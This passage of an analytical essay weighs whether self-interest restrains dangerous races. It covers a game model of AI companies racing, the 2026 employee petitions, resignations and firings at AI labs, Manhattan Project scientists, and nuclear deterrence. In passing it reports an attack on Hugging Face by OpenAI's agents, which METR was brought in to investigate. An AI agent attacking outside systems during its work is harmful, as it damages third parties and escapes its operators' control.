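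Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent if every company spent 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent. It would fall further, but the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4 per cent.

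If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that the companies would slow to the pace the common rule would set. In practice, they would publish late or keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

The numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and then calculates how strong competition would have to be to make them do so if the scenario were right. The result therefore isn't evidence that real competition is this strong.

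If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 per cent, and the companies' neglect of shared danger becomes the larger cause. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, or a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would produce the assumed race. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI below 12 per cent, though a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than AI development in general.

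The companies in the model also can't change their research share during the takeoff, and they earn nothing from customers until it ends. A company that could respond to its rivals might be easier to restrain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's work, or might sprint when it saw a chance to win. The common rule may set a pace that is too fast or too slow for society, because it ignores the benefits to customers and the deaths of people outside the companies. The model more reliably shows that a rule binding every company does far more than one company's restraint.

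### Why a race isn't inevitable

People often decline to develop technologies that look valuable, and Katja Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives examples. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about half a million people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or alter the genes of future children, even though a country might gain a competitive advantage from doing so. Countries held back without first negotiating a treaty, and when a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that became babies, China imprisoned him.

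These examples show that people don't always build whatever would give them an advantage, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A country that edited its children's genes would wait decades for the benefit, so its rivals had little reason to hurry, and no large industry depended on the work. AI companies are earning money now and fear being a few months behind. We also can't use Grace's list to estimate how often people give up a valuable technology, because it doesn't count the ones they went on to build.

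Biological weapons better fit the claim that exposure to a danger restrains people. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that states have rarely used them because they are quite likely to infect the user. The treaty against them has weak provisions, so fear of punishment is a less convincing explanation. But an army may also avoid a weapon because it is slow and unreliable, in which case the army gives up very little by not using it.

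A high enough risk can stop a race in both the two-company model with separate risks and the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that people who favour racing underestimate the risks, overestimate their own side's gains and neglect the alternatives. If that is right, builders may be closer than they think to the point where restraint is in their own interest.

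The builders all have to recognise the danger, however, because one sceptic can be enough to keep a race going. Suppose one company in the game thinks each racer adds a 40 per cent risk, while its rival thinks each adds 10 per cent. The rival races whatever the worried company does. The worried company would join a mutual pause, but if the rival races, it expects a payoff of 25.2 from racing and 24 from holding back, so it races too. If it could persuade the rival that the risk was 40 per cent, a mutual pause would become stable. If both believed the risk was 45 per cent, each would hold back whatever the other did.

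## What worried scientists and employees can change

The models of AI races treat each company as a single decision-maker, but companies and weapons projects employ hundreds or thousands of people. Many of those who fear the technology have no formal say in whether to build it. They can argue with their superiors, warn the public or stop working. Their influence depends largely on how much the organisation needs them.

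### Physicists before and after the bomb

In 1939 physicists had great influence over atomic weapons, because hardly anyone else knew they were possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Szilard also asked colleagues to stop publishing results that could help the Germans. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, but in 1940 Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold measurements suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans chose heavy water instead, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much Fermi's silence influenced that choice.

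By 1944 the US Army ran the project, and a worried physicist could do much less. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one, he asked to leave, and left on Christmas Eve. Rotblat later recalled that security officers suspected him of spying and that he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Nobody else followed him, and the first test took place less than seven months later.

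Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before Hiroshima. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the reason many scientists had given for joining, but they kept working. According to Rotblat, some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives, and others feared for their careers.

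In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that the United States needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

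Franck took the report to Washington but failed to meet the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. Four leading physicists, including Fermi and Arthur Compton, then told the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite scientists who agreed with them.

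Szilard's petition, dated 17 July, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels so that nobody could accuse the signatories of breaking secrecy. Compton forwarded it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July, and Truman almost certainly never saw the petition.

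The signatories didn't speak for the whole laboratory. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, 46 per cent chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. That wording could mean anything from a blast over an empty bay to the destruction of a city. Another 15 per cent wanted the bomb used in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 39 per cent preferred a harmless demonstration or no use at all. Even a united laboratory would probably have failed, because Chicago had finished most of its part of the work and a strike would hardly have delayed the attack.

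The scientists' position weakened further after the war. In 1949 the government's senior advisers on atomic energy, led by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the effort a few months later, and other physicists, notably Edward Teller, were eager to do the work. In 1954 the government withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings that examined his opposition to the new weapon.

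Scientists had more success against nuclear testing, because they could take their case against it to the public. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Researchers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Governments also needed physicists to tell them whether they could detect cheating on a test ban, and experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to design a monitoring network. By then Rotblat had helped to found Pugwash, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together.

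The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect and gave parents less reason to fear fallout. The superpowers used underground tests to develop warheads for decades. The scientists had helped end a visible harm to the public but gained little control over the weapons.

### Scientists an oil company could do without

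Exxon's climate researchers had even less leverage over their employer. The company needed geologists and engineers to find and pump oil, but if everyone who worked on its climate projections had resigned in 1982, it would have sold just as much petrol the next day. The researchers could and did publish their results in scientific journals, whose readers had no control over where Exxon drilled.

Some of the people who build AI companies' products are worried about catastrophic risk. A company that lost most of these employees at once would be in serious trouble.

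### Two occasions when staff got their way

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees overruled their board. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to benefit humanity rather than earn money for investors. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal a few days earlier. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

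The employees had rare skills and other jobs to go to, and they acted together before the board could find replacements. They also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Many may have acted from loyalty, or from anger at how little the board explained. It isn't clear that the board was defending safety, since the law firm that later reviewed the events blamed a breakdown in trust rather than worries about OpenAI's products. But the board, which was created to put humanity ahead of profit, couldn't remove the chief executive against the wishes of the staff.

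Employees could in principle force a company to slow down with a similar threat, but to reduce the danger they would have to threaten to stop the work altogether. If OpenAI's employees had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same systems there, and Microsoft would not have paid them to stop.

Google's employees won some restraint in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. But the contract was tiny by Google's standards, so giving it up cost the company little. Other companies took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025.

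### The July 2026 petition

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' warning, came out on 28 July 2026. A copy of the launch-day list has 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 by early August. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported that the signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* names Dario Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as signatories.

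The statement was modest. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or threaten to stop work if the government ignored them.

They addressed Washington rather than their own managers because, they wrote, "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. Their managers largely agreed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks.

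Szilard had to get his petition past his superiors, while at least two of the AI companies' leaders welcomed this one. Their approval made the petition more useful in Washington, because officials could not easily dismiss it as the complaint of a few disgruntled employees. But it also makes the petition poor evidence that employees would defy their employers. Despite the leaders' approval, 267 of the launch-day signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have disliked publicity, but others presumably thought that signing could hurt them.

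### Resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon took a larger personal risk. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested.

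Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", though he didn't say their safety work was fake. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought this work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

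Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

Rotblat had left in silence, whereas Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Within a week, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* lists several causes besides Coxon, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic report about users who had sought help with research relevant to biological weapons. Amodei had also signed the July petition before Coxon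 resigned. Coxon probably had more effect on when the executives spoke and how many people listened than on what the executives believed.

David Robinson then left OpenAI on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, Robinson wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which was becoming too dangerous as its systems grew more capable. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its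 models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

### What keeps employees quiet

Employees have a lot of money to lose. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. An employee who owned 0.001% of such a company would have shares worth more than $10 million. Companies usually hand over shares in stages, so a worried employee often has a financial reason to stay a few more months.

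Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and his refusal became public in May 2024. OpenAI then apologised and released former staff from the promise. Such terms can do harm even if a company never enforces them, because the people who know most about a danger have signed them and may stay silent.

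Most employees also think they are replaceable. Coxon described colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried to do their own part as safely as possible, although they saw a decent chance of everything getting out of control. Each may be right that quitting alone would change little. Several hundred quitting together would have a much larger effect, but none of them can count on the others to join.

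Secrecy makes it harder for worried scientists and employees to find out who would join them, and harder for outsiders to judge a warning. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. The three researchers feared that their colleagues would now be less willing to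 disagree openly, which could happen whoever is right.

### Whether to stay or leave

The day before OpenAI defended those dismissals, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter asking AI researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He wrote that he had once played down the risks himself because he loved his work, and that he had believed what he needed to believe to continue. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a good safety researcher may even speed up the race, because a model that behaves well in tests can be sold sooner.

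Bengio admitted that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than anyone outside. He also has an interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invited readers to join organisations like it. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so people who left would have somewhere to work.

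The best argument for staying is that if everyone who fears AI resigns, people who fear it less will take over the safety tests. In the week when Robinson left, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed its safety tests. That decision depended on people inside the company who ran the tests and took the results seriously. Bengio's appeal is aimed at safety-minded staff, many of whom do little to make models more capable, so a company could lose all of its safety researchers and still develop new models at almost the same speed.

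How easily an employee can be replaced affects both the case for staying and the case for leaving. Suppose a company could replace a safety researcher with someone 90 per cent as good. If the researcher left, the company would lose only a tenth of one person's safety work, and a small outside organisation might gain almost a whole person's. The calculation changes if the replacement would approve a launch that the researcher would have fought. The case for staying is weaker for someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable. His leaving slowed the company down if he was hard to replace, and otherwise the world lost little.

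Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which assesses the risks of AI companies' systems from outside. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped in the race. Benton doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening in them. He thought independent checks could change that, though evaluators still depend on companies' willingness to let them in.

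An employee can also resign only once, whereas a threat to resign can remain in place. OpenAI's staff got what they wanted in 2023 by threatening to leave, without having to do so. Worried researchers could agree in advance that they would all stop work if their company took a specified step, such as releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. This would give them more power than resigning one by one. They would need to trust one another, and enough of the people who make models more capable would have to join.

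### What whistleblower protection adds

Employees who can report a danger safely don't have to choose between keeping quiet and resigning. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, so they offer little help when the dangerous activity is legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in June 2024 in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

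California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

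The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would probably not have covered a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It also doesn't give staff a general right to take their concerns to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR. And the law can't replace the shares an employee gives up by resigning.

A report also has to reach someone who can act on it. Szilard sent his petition through the authorised route, but Groves still had it when the order to bomb went out. Today, an attorney general warned about a training run might have no clear power to stop it. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).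 If companies had to disclose such incidents, the public would depend less on employees willing to risk their careers.

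## What nuclear-armed states did when their own survival was at stake

If fear of dying makes anyone careful with a dangerous technology, it should make the leaders of nuclear-armed states careful. They live in the cities an enemy would hit first, and unlike worried scientists, they have the authority to act. They could protect themselves by never using nuclear weapons or by getting rid of them. No government has used one in war since August 1945, but nine still have them.

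### How deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. To deter a nuclear attack, a government needs weapons that would survive the attack, a way to order their launch afterwards, and an enemy that believes it would give the order. If a country has 200 missiles and its enemy destroys 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack, the remaining ten can still destroy ten cities. Governments also hide missiles in submarines, and an attacker is unlikely to destroy even 95 per cent of those.

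This is why a president who attacked could expect personal disaster within the hour, while one who only built more missiles would run a much smaller risk.

Deterrence can also give governments a reason to launch quickly. A government that expects an attack to destroy its missiles on the ground will want to launch them as soon as its radars show the attack coming. This makes its threat of retaliation more believable, but a faulty radar could then start a war.

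### Why nobody has used the bomb since 1945

The superpowers backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, but their own forces rarely fought each other. India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and kept the war to a small area. Leaders who feared retaliation would behave this way.

Fear of retaliation can't explain all of the restraint. Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so no one could have retaliated in kind. Yet in July 1948 President Truman told a few generals and officials that they shouldn't use the bomb "unless we absolutely have to". Bunk's *For Decades, a Treaty Contained the Threat of Nuclear Weapons* reports that he had grown more solemn after reading what the first two bombs had done. The United States later lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without victory,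 but neither used nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Nuclear weapons would have been of little use against guerrillas, and both governments had to consider their enemies' powerful allies. But leaders also seem to have believed that using the bomb was wrong, or that it would make them outcasts. Political scientists call this the nuclear taboo, and it can restrain even a leader who is in no personal danger.

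### What the Cuban crisis changed

The clearest evidence of leaders acting on fear comes from October 1962, when American spy planes found that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. His adviser Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If so, Kennedy accepted an enormous risk to himself and his family, perhaps because he thought giving way would lead to a worse confrontation later.

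Both leaders then made concessions to avoid a war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, a long message from Moscow took about half a day to reach Kennedy in translation, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. They signed the ban on most nuclear tests that August.

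The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition Risk Reduction During the Cold War* describes steps like these as "self-interested self-restraint" between governments that still disagreed about nearly everything else. The steps also carried little risk, because neither side could gain by cheating on a hotline and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests.

Under the more ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and those with them promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own weapons. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* similarly says that the costly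 policies the United States has used to stop the bomb from spreading may have prevented a tragedy, but that this is hard to prove or disprove.

The superpowers supported the treaty because they would be safer if fewer countries could attack them. But it mostly restrained other countries, and it set no date by which the superpowers had to give up any warheads.

The Cuban crisis also made the arms race worse. In 1962 the Soviet Union had about 3,300 warheads and the United States about 25,500. A Soviet diplomat told an American diplomat that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and by 1986 the Soviet Union had about 40,000 warheads. The world's total peaked that year at about 70,300, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025).

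Deterrence required far fewer warheads. Pentagon analysts calculated in the 1960s that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would kill more people but destroy hardly any more industry.

The United States wanted many of the extra warheads for "damage limitation", which means destroying the enemy's missiles before they can be launched. A president who fears for American cities has a selfish reason to want this. But the enemy's leaders then worry that their missiles won't survive, so they build more, and the president needs more warheads to destroy those. The same personal danger that discouraged leaders from attacking therefore encouraged them to keep building weapons.

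### Mistakes that nearly started a war

Deterrence works on a leader deciding whether to strike first, but it helps less when an officer believes the enemy has already attacked.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Staff checked the radars and satellites, which showed nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

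Leaders could also lose control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, even when they wanted to avoid war, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did during the Cuban crisis. At the height of the crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and thought that war might have begun. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

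The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the American side of this problem in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), comparing two theories about dangerous technology. The optimistic theory is that organisations can run it safely if they make safety a priority, train their people well and have backups for everything. The pessimistic theory is that serious accidents are bound to happen in any system so complicated that nobody can foresee how its parts will interact, and so fast that nobody can stop a failure from spreading. Sagan found that the pessimistic theory fitted the records better, even though nuclear weapons should have been a hard test for it, since no organisation has a better reason to be careful than one that handles them.

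During the Cuban missile crisis, an alarm meant to protect bases from sabotage nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. One night, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer stopped them on the runway.

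Sagan found that safety competed with other goals inside the armed forces. Commanders earned credit for being ready to fight immediately, and they had reasons to hide or explain away mistakes that others could have learned from.

In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks, called "permissive action links", for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a mutinous officer or an ally might have seized one. The locks prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without a code from higher up. Many commanders objected, because a lost code or a jammed lock could stop them from firing in a war. The Navy's missile submarines went without an equivalent until the late 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force had for years set the unlocking code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied this.

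These commanders were as exposed to nuclear war as anyone, because an enemy would have aimed at their bases first. But they dealt with readiness every day, while an accidental war remained hypothetical. Their organisation also rewarded them for readiness and could hardly reward them for preventing an accidental war, because nobody could show that one would otherwise have happened.

### Luck and incentive

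Political scientist Matthew Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, compares the role of luck in the peace since 1945 to its role in landing a plane safely. A safe landing is mostly due to the pilot's skill and good engineering, but planes occasionally crash anyway. No airline expects to fly forever without an accident, and Rendall thinks we shouldn't expect nuclear deterrence to work forever without failing either. He considers the yearly risk of nuclear war closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million.

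Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, which makes 77 years without a nuclear war. If the risk had been the same every year, it would have these consequences:

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in a four-year term | Chance of one in the next 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 1% | 46% | 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 2% | 19% | 95% |

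A 5 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war is hard to believe after such a long peace. But a peace this long is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, so it doesn't help us much to choose between those two figures. The difference matters because at 1 per cent, a child born today would have nearly an even chance of seeing a nuclear war before the age of 60.

Even if the risk is low, deterrence might have little to do with it. Rendall notes that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century in modern times. If such wars occurred at random at that rate, there would be about a one-in-five chance of 81 years without any, even if nuclear weapons made no difference.

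How leaders behaved in crises is therefore better evidence for self-interest than the length of the peace. Kennedy and Khrushchev both accepted some humiliation to avoid a war. Deterrence also helped Petrov judge that the alarm was false, because he knew that a small attack would be suicidal for the Americans. But it was luck that the alarm showed five missiles rather than five hundred. Self-interest probably made a deliberate attack very unlikely, but avoiding an accidental one depended much more on luck.

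### The failure to control the bomb in 1946

Governments had their best chance to give up nuclear weapons when only the United States had any. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and experts in March 1946, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would do only harmless atomic work themselves. Any national uranium plant would break the rules, so inspectors wouldn't have to guess what it was for. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other governments would have perhaps a year to respond before it could build bombs.

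Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. The Americans tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. The negotiations never produced an agreement.

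Stalin had probably already decided to build the bomb. According to the historian David Holloway, he signed a decree on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, that turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. He saw the American use of the bomb as a move against the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examine this period for lessons about other technologies. They find that radical plans for international control can win wide support when people face such a danger, but this support may be shallow or cynical. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, counts 1946 and the period after the Cold War as the only two times American leaders seriously considered abolishing nuclear weapons.

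Self-interest worked against an agreement in 1946. Stalin feared an American monopoly on the bomb more than the bomb itself, and the obvious way to protect himself was to build one too. The Americans feared that if they disarmed first, the Soviets would build bombs in secret. Both governments were close to the position of companies in the two-company game that regard losing as no better than death, and such companies will race at almost any level of risk.

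### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) offers a broader explanation of why nuclear weapons still exist. "Macrosecuritisation" means persuading governments that something threatens all of humanity and calls for extraordinary measures. The article argues that this failed with the bomb because people initially disagreed about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but Truman was only half convinced, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

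By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their armies and alliances around the bomb. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change while it is new, before anyone knows how much harm it will do. Walker (2020) describes nuclear weapons as deeply embedded, because the states that have them are attached both to the weapons and to old habits and attitudes.

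The article's other explanation is that the harm is rare and extreme. Many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars but would lead to a far worse one if deterrence failed. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent, a president would have a 96 per cent chance of finishing a four-year term without one. Keeping the weapons gives the president status and protection immediately. Giving them up would mean a fight with the armed forces and anxious allies, and most of the benefit would go to people who aren't yet born. Every later president faces the same choice until the war comes. Rendall had written earlier, in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, that deterrence gives people now alive "a better chance of dying in bed".

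Ordinary people seem to make this calculation less coldly. In the 1980s, Americans' survey answers implied that they thought they had about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet in most years few called nuclear war one of the country's main problems. When researchers asked why, the most common answer was that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. In two surveys in 2018, Americans still put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent.

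These answers fit poorly with the idea that people who believe they are in danger will insist on safety. Some may not mean much, since people often answer "50 per cent" when they have no idea. Even someone who sincerely expects a nuclear war within 50 years has little reason to act this week, and may not know what to do.

The lock-in argument explains the decades after 1950 better than it explains 1946. If Stalin had fully believed that the bomb threatened humanity, he would probably still have wanted one while the Americans had a monopoly. Agreement about the danger wasn't enough to bring about disarmament later either. In October 1986 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who both feared nuclear war, met in Reykjavik and seriously discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Reagan wanted to develop a defence against missiles and Gorbachev wanted to confine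 the work to the laboratory. Reagan hoped to protect Americans, but a defence that worked would have left the Soviets unable to retaliate.

A nuclear-armed state can disarm, as South Africa did around 1990 when it dismantled the six bombs it had built. Its arsenal was small and secret, its government was about to lose power, and the war on its borders was ending, so it had much less to give up than the United States or Russia.

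### Why the arsenals shrank

The number of warheads has fallen by 83 per cent from its 1986 peak, to 12,187 in January 2026. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent arms control for it.

Rendall attributes Gorbachev's offers to the West partly to economic trouble and partly to deep concern about nuclear war. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to destroy all their medium-range ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 they signed the first treaty to make deep cuts in long-range weapons. That September President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev responded in kind within ten days.

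Leaders made the deepest cuts to their nuclear arsenals when the Cold War was ending and the weapons had lost much of their purpose, rather than when war seemed most likely. This suggests that fear for their own survival was not the main reason. Both sides also kept enough weapons to destroy each other, so the cuts barely changed what an American or Russian president would personally lose in an all-out war, though they would make such a war less deadly for the rest of the world.

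### Since New START expired

Before New START ended on 5 February 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits on long-range weapons for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The US government wants a new agreement that also includes China and covers Russia's short-range weapons. China refuses to take part at this stage because it has 620 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000.

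The treaty had also let each side learn about the other's forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, expects that without that information both sides will plan for the worst, which could drive an arms race neither wants.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks. Trump said of nuclear weapons: "It's not an easy thing to do – give them up." Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war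 in 2022, when they at least mentioned a world without nuclear weapons as the final goal. Negotiations had still not begun in December.

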